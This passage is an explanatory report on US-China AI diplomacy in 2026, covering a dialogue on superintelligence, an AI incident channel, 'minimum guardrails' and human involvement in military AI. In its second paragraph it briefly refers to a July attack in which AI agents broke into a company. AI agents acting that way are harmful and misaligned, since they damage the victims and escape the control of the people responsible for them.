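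Xi visited Washington in late September, days after Stanford HAI published its article. The White House then released a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and they would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments, not only the White House, announced the channel.

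Neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American company as in the July attack, Beijing might not know for a week, just as OpenAI didn't. It would then have to decide whether to admit that a Chinese company was responsible. A channel is most useful when the governments have agreed in advance what they must report and how quickly.

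Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, which supports Lee's point about cooperation.

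Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could oppose global rules and still make an agreement with China, but he has also said that he doesn't want to slow down.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the trip's main achievements, but he is their only source for the agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military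 AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or merely that someone starts the system. Either way, the promise limits how armies use AI and wouldn't delay training runs.

| Commitment | In writing? | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes, in the White House fact sheet | No |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, and both governments announced it | No |
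| "Minimum guardrails" | No published details | Impossible to tell |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Reported only on Bessent's word | No |

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, and their inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in 1988, 25 years after the hotline. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could fully automate software engineering in much less time than that, with median estimates between 2027 and 2030.
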